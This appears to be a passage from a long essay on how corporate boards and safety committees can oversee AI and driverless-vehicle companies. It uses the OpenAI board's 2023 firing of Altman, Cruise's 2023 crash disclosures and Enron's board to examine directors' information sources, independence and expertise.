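How much a second source helps depends on its quality and its independence from management. Suppose managers at various companies propose 1,000 systems for release, of which 100 are unsafe. Management reports that all 900 safe systems are safe, but it also reports that 80 of the unsafe ones are safe, because it either missed the problem or hid it.

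Of the 980 systems reported to the committee as safe, 80 are unsafe, so a system reported as safe has an 8.2 percent chance (80/980) of being unsafe. The chance was 10 percent before the report, so the committee learns very little from it.

A second, independent channel that flags half of the unsafe systems and never raises a false alarm would flag 40 of the 80 unsafe systems that management called safe. If it doesn't flag a system, that system is one of the remaining 940, of which 40 are unsafe, so the chance that it is unsafe falls to 4.3 percent. A third channel, equally good and also independent, would lower the chance to 2.2 percent.

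If the second channel only repeats management's account, it will carry no warning whenever management says "safe", and the chance stays at 8.2 percent. The two reports would agree, but that would give the committee no more reason to believe either one.

Most real channels fall in between. An internal auditor, for example, might flag half of all unsafe systems but find mostly the obvious problems, including all 20 that management admits to. She would then catch only 30 of the 80 hidden ones, and the chance would be 5.3 percent. So the committee should ask each source what it has found that management had not reported.

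False alarms are a problem too. If the second channel also flagged 5 percent of safe systems, the committee would receive 85 warnings about systems that management called safe, and 45 of them would be false. Executives could fairly complain that more than half of the resulting delays were unnecessary. A committee can limit these delays by treating a warning as a reason to order another test, and delaying the release only as long as the test takes.

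### What OpenAI's directors had not heard

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three of the board's six members at the time, including Altman, worked for the company, and the other three were outsiders.

Helen Toner, one of the outsiders, explained the decision on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned the company's startup fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which she thought made it basically impossible for the board to know how well those processes were working.

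In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey, who wrote a biography of Altman, reported two specific incidents. In late 2022 Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, an outside director learned of the test from an employee in the hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

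These accounts come largely from people who wanted Altman gone or from reporting that drew on them. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In its summary of the findings, the company attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and said it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The launch of ChatGPT is also less shocking than it sounds, because OpenAI's staff considered it a modest research preview of technology that was already available, and few expected it to become so popular.

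Still, a safety committee would need to know about incidents like those involving GPT-4. The directors learned the truth in one case because Toner asked to see a document, which took very little effort. In the other, they learned it through a chance encounter in a hallway, which is a source independent of management but not one a board can count on.

The outside directors' best source was another board member, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who sent them a 52-page memo about Altman's behavior. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved, and that he had come to appreciate the importance of firsthand knowledge. The directors should probably have had someone check those claims before they fired Altman.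 He returned within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave.

### Who knew what at Cruise

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

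Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told officials and the media. The firm interviewed 88 current and former workers and reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders and lawyers, knew about the dragging before Cruise met with officials on October 3. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging in those meetings. They planned to rely on the full video to show it, but internet problems at three meetings probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also continued to give journalists an account of the crash that omitted the dragging.

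Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The firm's main findings are about regulators and the press, but outside directors at a briefing are in much the same position. They hear from a few people who have seen the evidence but are worried about something else. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their taxi had caused the crash, and they were right that it hadn't. A director who listened to them could have learned this without learning what the board needed to know.

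The information gap at Cruise was also easy to close in principle, because so many people knew what had happened. Asking almost anyone who had worked on the crash that night "What did the car do after it hit her?" would have been enough. A gap is much harder to close when only two engineers know about the problem, or when nobody does.

### A safety chief and internal auditors

The committee could have someone ask such questions full-time. Many companies already have a head of safety, but that person usually reports to the chief executive or another executive. The committee could instead hire the head of safety, set her pay and require its consent before she is fired. As a compromise, American banking rules require chief risk officers at the largest banks to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive.

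The safety chief's colleagues may start to treat her as an inspector and stop telling her things, which is a bigger drawback than her salary. They would do so for the same reason that the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model stops talking to a strict board. Management can also weaken her without changing her job title, by refusing her staff and computing power or by making the real decisions in meetings she does not attend. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said that his safety team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. The committee should therefore approve the safety chief's budget and ask her at every meeting what she has requested and not received.

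An internal audit department is more separate from the work it examines. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, argue that part-time directors need an independent ally inside the company, and that internal audit can be one. In another paper, Schuett argues that frontier AI developers need an internal audit department that reports to the board and checks whether the company's risk management works. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, similarly want an audit function that is free from peer pressure and can challenge decisions.

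At the taxi company, an internal auditor might pick 20 doubts that managers had marked as resolved, read the original notes, and ask the people who raised the doubts whether they agreed. If five of them said no, the committee would know it could not trust the list.

The NYSE requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but most privately held AI companies have no such obligation. Setting one up costs money, slows engineers down, and requires people who understand AI evaluations, most of whom could earn more building models. Schuett accepts that senior management can capture internal auditors. Managers can do this quietly by negotiating an audit plan that covers paperwork, asking for softer wording in drafts, or promising auditors their next job on a product team. A committee can resist by choosing the audit topics itself and reading the first draft as well as the final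 one.

Schuett and colleagues also discuss giving some of this work to a separate ethics board, but they doubt that a part-time board would have enough time to review a company's risk management properly. The same concern applies just as much to a committee of directors.

### Talking to engineers

Private conversations with engineers are the least expensive remedy. The NYSE requires audit committees to meet separately from time to time with management, internal auditors and the outside auditor. A safety committee could likewise spend two hours before each major decision with engineers who worked on the tests, without their managers.

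Management can easily make the committee's conversations with engineers less informative by choosing which engineers take part. It can also coach them beforehand or ask them afterwards what they said. The committee should choose the engineers itself and talk to enough of them that nobody can work out who said what.

The committee's chance of learning about a problem also depends on which engineers it talks to. Suppose that five of the taxi company's 100 engineers know that the simulator has no articulated buses. If the directors talk to ten engineers at random, they have about a 42 percent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If all five belong to a simulator team of 20, and the directors talk to only five members of that team at random, the chance is about 81 percent. In either case, the directors still have to ask a question that prompts someone to mention the missing buses.

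Engineers may stay quiet even in private because they own shares or like their boss. Those who speak up can also be mistaken or have a grudge. As Sutskever's memo also shows, a director who hears something alarming should ask for the test or document behind it before she confronts the chief executive.

A whistleblower line instead lets an engineer decide when to speak. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and a research lead who threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. A contact point inside the company but independent of management could hear the engineer's concern without exposing sensitive information to the public. They call this role very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. For instance, a careless investigator might reveal the engineer's identity, and nobody at the company would use the line again.

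California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to offer an anonymous reporting process to employees who work on catastrophic risks, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. But a company might release two models in a quarter, so a committee could ask to see urgent reports within a day.

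A hotline for employees to report safety concerns to directors costs little to run, but investigating the reports takes skilled people, and some reports will be about salaries or personal feuds. Management can weaken the hotline by having the human resources department sort the reports first, so that a safety concern reaches the directors as a workplace dispute or not at all. Management can also make departing employees afraid to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements included a threat to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after journalists reported on them.

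### Incident logs and recorded dissent

A committee could ask for the company's incident log exactly as engineers wrote it, instead of relying on people to come forward. At Cruise, a director would have learned more from an entry with the full video than from the briefing.

A complete crash log is too long for an outside director to review in full. Waymo's cars were in 797 crashes in six months under the broad federal definition, which counts any contact. Spending ten minutes on each would take a director about 133 hours, almost half the time she works for the board in a year. She would instead have to read a random sample and the worst cases, with help from someone who reports to the committee. Receiving the complete log also makes it harder for directors to say later that no warning reached them, so their lawyers may prefer a summary.

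Managers who dislike the incident log can change what goes into it. They might classify a near miss as a software issue, split one event into several small ones, or discuss serious problems only by phone. They can also add so many trivial entries that directors struggle to find the serious ones. To prevent some of this, the committee could set its own definition of an incident and occasionally compare the log with repair records or customer complaints.

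Warning levels that the company sets in advance would make the log much more useful. Campos and colleagues propose that a developer first decide how much risk is tolerable, such as no more than a 10 percent chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses two kinds of measurement:

- Key risk indicators track how dangerous a model could be, for example through its score on certain hacking tasks.
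- Key control indicators track how well the safeguards work, for example through the share of harmful requests that they block.

If a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the matching control indicator has to reach a set level. A committee could have the company's systems send it both numbers automatically, so that no manager has to decide whether a result is worth mentioning. But managers would usually propose the thresholds, and they could pick ones that no model is likely to reach. The committee should ask which past models would have crossed them. If none would have, the thresholds may be too high to be useful.

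Recorded dissent gives directors the reasoning of a person who knows the system and disagrees with the safety case, which they can't get from numbers. A simple rule would let anyone who worked on the safety case attach a one-page objection, which the committee would receive unedited. Writing one takes about an hour. The main drawback is that an objection could become evidence in a lawsuit after an accident, so company lawyers may discourage people from writing one.

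Management can usually suppress dissent without forbidding it, by asking for objections after announcing the launch date or by answering a one-page objection with 40 pages that no director has time to read. Often people keep quiet just because they know what the boss wants. To get around this, the committee could ask ten engineers to write down, separately and before any discussion, how likely they think a serious failure is in the first year. If nine write 1 percent and the tenth writes 20 percent, the directors know whom to talk to first, provided they can identify that engineer without telling management.

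None of these remedies would reveal the missing buses if no engineer had thought of them.

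## Independence and expertise in choosing committee members

The argument against board committees starts from the claim that outside directors cannot check the evidence in a safety case. The obvious reply is that a board can appoint outsiders who can. For example, a director who had built driving simulators might well think of the buses.

This reply is partly right, but an expert usually knows one field, and a safety case draws on many. Suppose the taxi company's case rests on 200 pieces of evidence, spread evenly over eight fields such as simulation, steering hardware and remote assistance. Two experts from different fields could judge 50 of them, and the committee would have to take the other 150 on trust. Even for those 50, the experts would mostly read written results, because they would rarely have time to rerun a test. An AI model's safety case can be even broader, since it may need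 people who understand biology and hacking as well as machine learning.

Most leading experts on driverless cars or frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and many have friends there or own shares in the industry. A board that wants expertise therefore has to decide how much independence to give up, and what kind.

### Three kinds of independence

A director is independent of management if the executives cannot reward or punish her. She is independent of investors if she does not profit when they do and does not owe her seat to one of them. Independence of judgment is harder to define, but it means that she will reach and defend conclusions that her colleagues, friends and profession would not welcome.

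A director can be independent in one respect but not in another. A venture capitalist who owns a fifth of a company can help to fire its chief executive, so he is independent of management, but he may want the next model released as much as anyone at the company. A retired diplomat with no shares and no friends in the industry may still adopt the view of whoever spoke last.

The automatic tests in the NYSE manual cover only jobs, money and family. Besides the ties described earlier, they rule out a director who works for the company's auditor, or who is an executive at another business whose pay committee includes an executive of the listed company. The board must also consider other relationships, including consulting and charitable ones, but it decides for itself which ones matter. None of the tests cover whether a director trained many of the company's engineers, or whether she has ever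 told a chief executive that he was wrong.

Some details of the rules would matter on a safety committee:

- A company can donate $5 million to the university where a director runs a machine-learning laboratory without triggering the test for business payments, because donations to tax-exempt organizations don't count. It has to disclose the gift only if the director is an executive officer of the university, which a professor normally isn't.
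- Someone who has just stepped down as interim chief executive can count as independent straight away.
- A company needs no majority of independent directors if one person or group holds more than half of the votes.

The exchange requires more for members of the pay committee: before appointing a director, the board must consider whether anyone pays her in a way that would impair her judgment about executives' pay. A company could easily adapt this for a safety committee by asking who pays the candidate and whether that payer would mind a delayed launch. These questions would identify a conflict of interest for a consultant whose main client sells sensors to the taxi company.

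OpenAI's early tax filings show how loosely a private organization can use the word "independent". Fan and Nguyen compared the filings with the names of OpenAI's directors. In its 2018 filing, OpenAI reported six independent directors, although its board seems to have had only seven members by then, including three employees. In its 2020 filing, it reported four, when five directors were not employees. The 2020 figure may be correct, because a director can lack independence for other reasons, but the 2018 figure is harder to explain.

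The exchange's automatic tests would also have missed some of the most serious conflicts on those boards. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he had founded, gave OpenAI $30 million, and he helped oversee its work on safety and governance. He resigned in the fall of 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. The NYSE's family tests cover relatives at the company, its auditor and its business partners, so his wife's role at a competitor would not have disqualified him. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments. Two more directors left by July, one of them to run for president, which is partly why the board had only six members when it fired Sam Altman that November.

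### An engineer or a judge

Suppose the taxi company has one seat left on its safety committee and two candidates. One is an engineer who built driving simulators at a rival for ten years. She once supervised the taxi company's head of simulation, and she owns shares in a firm that makes sensors for driverless cars. The other is a retired judge who has no shares in the industry, has never met anyone at the company, and cannot read a simulation log. Both would probably pass the NYSE's independence tests.

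The engineer might ask for the simulator's list of vehicles at her first meeting and see that every bus on it is rigid. But if her former colleague told her that the software treats an articulated bus as a long truck, she might let it go, because her own team did the same. She might also accept the industry's usual safety metrics without asking whether they are fair to people who live on the taxi routes.

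The judge would be very unlikely to find the gap in the simulator himself. If the head of simulation told him that the simulated vehicles represent 99.7 percent of traffic, he could not say whether that was good enough. But he has spent years listening to people avoid questions, and he might notice that he had asked about buses and heard about traffic in general. He would also have no old friendship to protect when he asked again.

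Invented numbers can illustrate what a committee gains from having both. If the engineer notices 60 percent of serious hidden flaws but presses management on only half of those, because she likes and trusts the staff, then alone she would act on 30 percent of the flaws. If the judge notices 10 percent and presses management on 90 percent of those, then alone he would act on 9 percent. If the two never compared notes, at least one of them would press management on about 36 percent of the flaws.

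If the engineer tells the judge everything she notices, together they know of about 64 percent of the flaws, assuming they notice flaws independently. The judge presses on nine-tenths of these, so the committee acts on about 58 percent, even if the engineer never confronts anyone. Most of the gain comes from their conversation. If the judge instead stays silent whenever the engineer seems satisfied, he adds nothing and the figure falls back to 30 percent.

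A company with only one seat should probably choose the engineer, because she can sell her shares in a day, while the judge could not learn to assess a simulator in a year. But selling the shares would not change her friendships or habits of thought, so the company would still need another director willing to argue with her.

### What studies of expert directors found

Most research on expert directors concerns finance, and the evidence that they help comes mainly from audit committees, which oversee the accuracy of the company's accounts.

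Agrawal and Chadha (2005), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, studied 159 American companies that had restated their earnings, which usually meant admitting that they had reported too much profit. They paired each with a company of similar size in the same industry that had not restated. In an earlier draft, Agrawal and Chadha (2003) reported that 18 percent of the restating companies had an independent director with a background in accounting or finance, compared with 44 percent of the others. They also estimated in that draft that if only one company in an otherwise similar pair had such a director, there was about a 20 percent chance that it was the one that had restated, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

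The proportion of independent directors, about 71 percent at the typical company in both groups, made no detectable difference. Most audit committees were fully independent, so the study provides little evidence about those that were not. The published version also reports that restatements were more common where the chief executive belonged to the founding family. This is a slight concern for AI companies, since founders run most of those that signed the White House accord.

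Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, examined share prices over the three days around 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees. Prices rose when the new member had accounting expertise but not when she had other financial expertise, and they rose mostly at companies that were already fairly well governed. These price changes reflect investors' expectations of a director rather than her later work. Still, they suggest that a committee needs expertise specific to its task and a company that will let the expert use it.

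Companies may define "expert" loosely. The magazine CFO reported on a study of 178 companies that all said in 2005 that they had a financial expert on the audit committee, but only 23 percent of those experts had an accounting background. An AI company could similarly describe a successful software executive as an expert in AI safety.

The main evidence against relying on experts comes from banks. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial expertise among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis. They performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis and clearly worse during it. In a 2010 draft, the link between expertise and poor results in the crisis was stronger at larger banks. According to the abstract of another 2010 version, banks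 with a higher share of independent directors had lower risk by market measures, so independence and expertise may have had opposite effects on risk at these banks.

Minton and colleagues think the experts supported risks that made sense for stockholders at the time and turned out badly. They reject the explanation that powerful chief executives chose experts who would approve anything. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) found something similar in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, which studied 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better, which the paper attributes to overconfident entrepreneurs on those boards.

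The accounting and banking results are compatible because the directors had different jobs. An accounting expert on an audit committee mostly checks whether numbers are correct. A banking expert on a board also helps decide how much risk to take, and may be comfortable with risks that would frighten an outsider. A safety committee has to do both jobs. An expert should help it decide whether the simulation results support the claim that the taxi drives well, but she may be too willing to accept danger to people on the street.

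The studies do not prove that the experts caused these results. Careful companies may be more likely to appoint accountants, and a sensible accountant may refuse to join a company whose books look strange. A bank that already planned to take more risk had good reason to hire people who understood that risk. Matching companies by size and industry does not rule out these explanations. The studies also measure earnings, share prices and bank risk. They do not cover directors appointed to judge whether a product might kill someone, so an AI or vehicle company can apply them only by analogy.

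### Experts on real boards

In 2025 Kodiak, a driverless-trucking company, made an appointment much like the engineer's when it gave a board seat to Mohamed Elshenawy, the former president and chief technology officer of Cruise. He helped run a driverless taxi service in several cities, so he could question a safety case in far more detail than most directors. But Kodiak's chief executive called his expertise "invaluable as we scale our product deployment". Boards often want technical experts for advice on growth, as banks did before the crisis. If Kodiak also wanted him to judge safety cases, it would be wise to pair him with someone who has never had to defend a driverless launch.

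Shailen Bhatt, a director at Aurora, another driverless-trucking company, ran the Federal Highway Administration until September 2024 and previously served on Aurora's own Safety Advisory Board. His time on the advisory board probably gave him useful knowledge of the subject, but it also means he had ties to the company before he joined its board. The other outside directors include a retired FedEx executive who worked on fleet automation and once advised Aurora, two venture capitalists, and senior executives from other industries. Only Chris Urmson, the chief executive and chairman, has a biography that describes building driverless vehicles. If Urmson said a risk was minor, the other directors might have trouble telling whether he was right.

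OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as the company described it in 2024, combined both kinds of member. It included Kolter, the machine-learning professor, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency and knows a lot about cybersecurity. The other two were a former general counsel, who was trained as a lawyer to question people, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive who knew the company's history. This is a good mix on paper, but all four would have to rely on others to judge a safety case that depended on biology.

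The list of candidates that Fan and Nguyen want the investors' trade association to keep could weaken directors' independence. They suggest it because startup investing is a tight-knit community, but a researcher who hopes for another board seat might not want investors to remember that she held up a release.

### Whether one expert makes the others defer

In their draft, Agrawal and Chadha also consider a "complacence" story, in which other members become less vigilant once an expert joins. If the expert then does little monitoring herself, the committee might be worse off than before. Their results suggest the opposite, at least for accounts, since companies with a financial expert had fewer restatements. But this is an average, and there are exceptions such as Enron, where an accounting professor chaired the audit committee.

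Safety committees may be more prone to this problem than audit committees. Everyone on an audit committee has to be financially literate, so the other members can follow much of what the accountant says. On a committee with one machine-learning professor, such as Kolter, the other members may lack that background and be tempted to stop reading once he is satisfied.

Committees can make deference to their expert less likely with fairly little effort. The lay members could write down their questions and doubts before the discussion, and the expert could speak last. If she is satisfied with a piece of evidence, she could explain why in words that a lay member, such as a judge, can repeat back to her. A second expert from a different company or field would help more, because the others would then hear two specialists disagree. Boeing's settlement called for at least three directors with relevant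 knowledge, which made it harder for any one of them to dominate.

Managers may defer too little to expert directors. Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, argue that experts need status as well as knowledge. They measured directors' status by the number of other boards they sat on and whether they had an elite education, and compared it with the status of the company's managers. Financial expertise reduced serious accounting irregularities only on committees that also had high status. About 2.8 percent of companies had an irregularity in any given year, and the chance was 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points lower when the committee had high relative status. This result depended on the status of the whole committee, not just the chair's.

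This suggests that a young safety researcher might find a flaw and still fail to get a famous chief executive to take it seriously. But the study found no similar effect on restatements caused by honest mistakes. High-status experts seem to deter managers from bending the rules. The missing buses are an oversight that nobody at the taxi company is trying to hide, so a distinguished committee could have that deterrent effect and still not learn about them.

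Choosing members for status also has a practical drawback. A director with four other board seats scores highly on status but has less time to read a safety case. The NYSE already addresses this problem for audit committees. If a member sits on the audit committees of more than three listed companies, the board must determine that she can still do the job, and the company must disclose that decision.

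### Pay and shares

The NYSE's limit on direct pay does not count board fees, however large. A fee of $300,000 might mean little to a technology executive but could be most of a retired professor's income. The professor could pass every independence test and still be afraid of losing her seat.

Owning shares causes a different problem. Suppose a director owns $1 million of the taxi company's stock. Launching now carries a 5 percent chance of a fatal crash that would halve the share price, an average loss to her of $25,000. Waiting three months for better tests would remove most of the danger, but it would let a rival get ahead and lower the share price by 10 percent, costing her $100,000. She would therefore have a financial reason to favor launching now, even though somebody might die. Shares could make her more cautious if she expected a crash to destroy the company, but she would still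 be weighing the loss to stockholders.

In a draft paper, Agrawal and Chadha found no link between restatements and independent directors who owned at least 5 percent of the company. This is some reassurance about directors owning shares, but it may not carry over to safety decisions. Restatements usually hurt stockholders, and delaying a launch for safety may hurt them too, so directors who own shares may have a reason to avoid both. A company can avoid the question by paying safety committee members a fixed cash fee whether or not it launches, barring them from owning shares in the company or its close rivals, and leaving concern for the share price to the rest of the board.

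Directors also have reputations to lose. *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* found that outside directors of companies that had overstated their earnings lost 25 percent of their seats on other boards, and audit committee members lost more. A director who approved a disastrous launch might lose seats in the same way, but one known for delaying launches might also stop being invited to join boards. Both risks matter less to a retired judge who wants no more seats.

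### Terms and removal

The NYSE's independence tests don't limit how long a director can serve. A director who has spent ten years with the same engineers may be better able to tell which of their promises are doubtful, but may also have stopped questioning them. D'Angelo had been on OpenAI's board for six years when the company announced its committee, which made him a useful source on past decisions. Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly in AI, and an engineer who left a laboratory in 2023 has no inside experience of how companies train models now.

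One compromise would be a six-year term with no reappointment, so that no member has to please anyone to keep her seat. If the four members of a committee started 18 months apart, only one would be replaced at a time, and the other three would remember the previous launch.

The power to appoint and remove members probably matters more than the length of their terms. The NYSE requires most listed companies to have a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors, which selects or recommends candidates and has sole authority over any search firm it uses. This keeps the chief executive from formally choosing the directors who monitor him. The rule may not change much by itself, since in Agrawal and Chadha's sample, which predates it, the chief executive appeared to pick directors at similar rates in restating companies (80 percent) and the others (82 percent).

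Removing a director from a committee is usually easier than removing her from the board. Stockholders vote on board seats, but in a Delaware company the other directors can ordinarily change a committee's membership. A chief executive with a friendly majority on the board could have a troublesome director moved to the pay committee before the next launch and present the move as routine. To prevent this, the committee's charter could require the other independent directors' consent and a published explanation for any change in membership, and forbid changes while a deployment decision is pending.

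Such rules protect a director from the rest of the board, so they would not have helped the four OpenAI directors who fired Altman in November 2023. According to Fan and Nguyen, the employees who threatened to leave also demanded that the board resign, and they named Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as the lead independent directors they wanted. Within two days Taylor chaired a new board, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on it.

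## What the Enron debate showed about independent directors

Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. A company looking for independent, expert directors might have chosen many of the people on its board. Most were outsiders, and a former accounting professor had chaired the audit committee for more than ten years. The board still approved deals that helped to ruin the company, so Enron is a hard test of the idea that a committee of outsiders can oversee technical work.

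*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examined the deals on behalf of Enron's own board. William Powers and Raymond Troubh had joined the board only after the deals became a scandal. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the deals, so he took no part in judging the directors. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) drew on interviews with 13 directors and more than a million pages of documents.

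### A board that looked right on paper

In 2001 Enron's board had 15 members, and only two, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, were running the company. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the six-member audit committee, was a former dean of Stanford's business school, and another member, John Wakeham, was a chartered accountant. The subcommittee thought only one of the six had limited familiarity with complex accounting, and few safety committees are as familiar with machine learning.

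The board's habits were less impressive. It normally met five times a year, for an hour or two each time, and its committee meetings were about as long. Directors spent between two hours and two days preparing for each meeting. They had regular contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers and did not routinely meet without management. They could remember only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal.

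Enron valued each director's pay for 2000 at about $350,000 in cash and stock, more than twice the average at large American companies. A majority of the outside directors had other financial ties to Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Wakeham $72,000 and another director, John Urquhart, $493,914 for consulting. Over five years, Enron and Lay gave nearly $600,000 to a cancer center where two directors had served as president.

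Of these ties, only Urquhart's fees would clearly fail the NYSE's current automatic tests. Wakeham's fees were below the $120,000 limit, and the tests don't count donations. Jaedicke is not on the subcommittee's list of directors with such ties.

### Partnerships run by the finance chief

Enron needed a good credit rating to run its trading business, so it wanted to report steady profits and little debt. It moved assets and debts into special purpose entities, which are companies set up for particular deals. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave an entity off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3 percent of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk throughout.

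Independent owners were hard to find. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, offered to raise the money through partnerships that he would manage and partly own, called LJM1 and LJM2. He was then supposed to get the best terms for both Enron and the partnerships' investors, who were on opposite sides of the deals. Enron's code of conduct prohibited such arrangements unless the chief executive approved them. Lay did, and the board ratified his decision three times in 1999 and 2000, the last time for a partnership that never started business.

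Directors gave the first approval by telephone on June 28, 1999, three days after receiving the papers by fax. In the same one-hour meeting, they also considered a stock split, a new corporate jet, an investment in a power plant and a reorganization of the company. Managers told them that LJM1 would protect Enron against a fall in the price of some technology shares it owned, at no cost to Enron, and could also pay it $50 million. Those terms were a reason for suspicion, because a party that takes on a risk normally charges for it.

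The largest of the later deals, the Raptors, worked in a similar way. Suppose Enron owned shares in a startup worth $100 million, and a Raptor entity promised to cover any loss. The entity's main asset was Enron stock, worth, say, $90 million. If the startup shares fell to $20 million, the entity would owe Enron $80 million, and Enron could report that it had lost nothing. But the $80 million would come from Enron's own stock, so Enron would be covering its own loss. If Enron's stock price also halved, the entity would have only $45 million, too little to cover the $80 million it owed.

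The Raptors supplied more than 80 percent of the pre-tax profit that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. By March 2001, two of them owed Enron about $500 million more than they could pay. When Enron ended the arrangement that fall, it announced an after-tax charge of $544 million and cut its stockholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Many investors sold their shares, and Enron was bankrupt within seven weeks.

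The directors knew that Fastow had a conflict of interest and adopted controls to contain it. The controls required the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to approve every deal with his partnerships, and the audit committee to review the deals once a year. In February 2000 the committee received a single sheet listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer. A year later it received a two-page list of twelve. Powers and colleagues estimated that each review took 10 to 15 minutes. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put it at 15 to 30, which would have allowed at most two and a half minutes for each deal on the second list.

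No member asked to see the approval form for any deal, although the forms were only a few pages long. Some forms were missing and others lacked signatures. The boxes certifying that a deal met various requirements were pre-checked. The accounting officer thought his job was mainly to confirm that the right people had signed, and the risk officer thought his was to assess risk. The directors believed both officers were judging whether the deals were fair to Enron, but neither had done so.

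The directors could have checked Fastow's profits without doing any accounting. In October 2000 the finance committee asked Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the pay committee, to find out how much Fastow was making from the partnerships. LeMaistre twice asked Enron's head of compensation for the outside income of all senior officers, without naming Fastow, because he did not want to start gossip. She did not provide it, and he let the matter drop. After newspapers reported on the partnerships a year later, he and another director telephoned Fastow. Fastow told them he had made $45 million, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes.

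### What the auditor told the audit committee

Arthur Andersen, Enron's outside auditor, briefed the audit committee on February 7, 1999. Its one-page handout rated parts of Enron's accounting as high, medium or low risk, and every issue had at least one high rating. The lead partner, David Duncan, wrote on his own notes that many of Enron's practices "push limits" and that others could take a different view of them. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001, and nobody on the committee asked for a second opinion.

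The warning may not have been clear. The committee never saw Duncan's notes, and the main evidence that he expressed these doubts aloud is a letter from a colleague's lawyer, written just before Andersen went on trial for destroying Enron documents. Andersen stood to gain if people believed that the directors had known. Jaedicke did not recall hearing that the practices pushed limits. He said Andersen usually expressed comfort with the deals when the committee asked about them, even in private. However, the page in front of him showed the high-risk ratings.

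On February 5, 2001, fourteen Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and how much he was earning, and decided to keep it. A week later, two partners who had reportedly attended that meeting told Enron's audit committee that they had found no material weaknesses. The committee reportedly also met them without management and asked whether they had any concerns. There is no evidence that they raised any about the partnerships. A private conversation is therefore a much weaker check if the person being questioned also has something to lose.

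Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over some of Enron's internal auditing and helped design the deals with Fastow's partnerships, so it was checking its own work. Jaedicke saw Andersen's involvement in the deals as an advantage, because accountants who were involved from the start could get the accounting right. At a Senate hearing, he agreed that he had never known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, and said that auditors who did so "would not last very long."

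*What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* (Winecoff, 2024) adds that the two companies' staff celebrated birthdays and went on vacation together. Rules about fees can do little about that kind of closeness.

### Whether the directors knew

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that much of what was wrong at Enron "was not concealed from its Board of Directors". It listed more than a dozen warnings over about three years and found that the directors had knowingly allowed risky accounting. All 13 directors it interviewed denied that they had failed in their duty and said they had reasonably relied on management, Andersen and Enron's law firm, Vinson & Elkins. Winokur testified that being a director is a part-time job and that nobody could blame the board for problems others had hidden from it. According to Time's *Enron's Board Games*, a lawyer for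 the directors called the subcommittee's report "very unfair".

Each side is right about some of the facts:

| Fact | What the directors knew |
|---|---|
| Fastow would be on both sides of deals with Enron | They knew and approved |
| Nearly half of Enron's assets were off its balance sheet | The finance committee saw the figures in October 2000 |
| The first Raptor would smooth reported profits without moving the risk elsewhere | The finance committee apparently heard this when it approved the deal |
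| Two more Enron finance officers helped to run LJM2 | They could have read it in a sales document; one director received a copy and threw it away |
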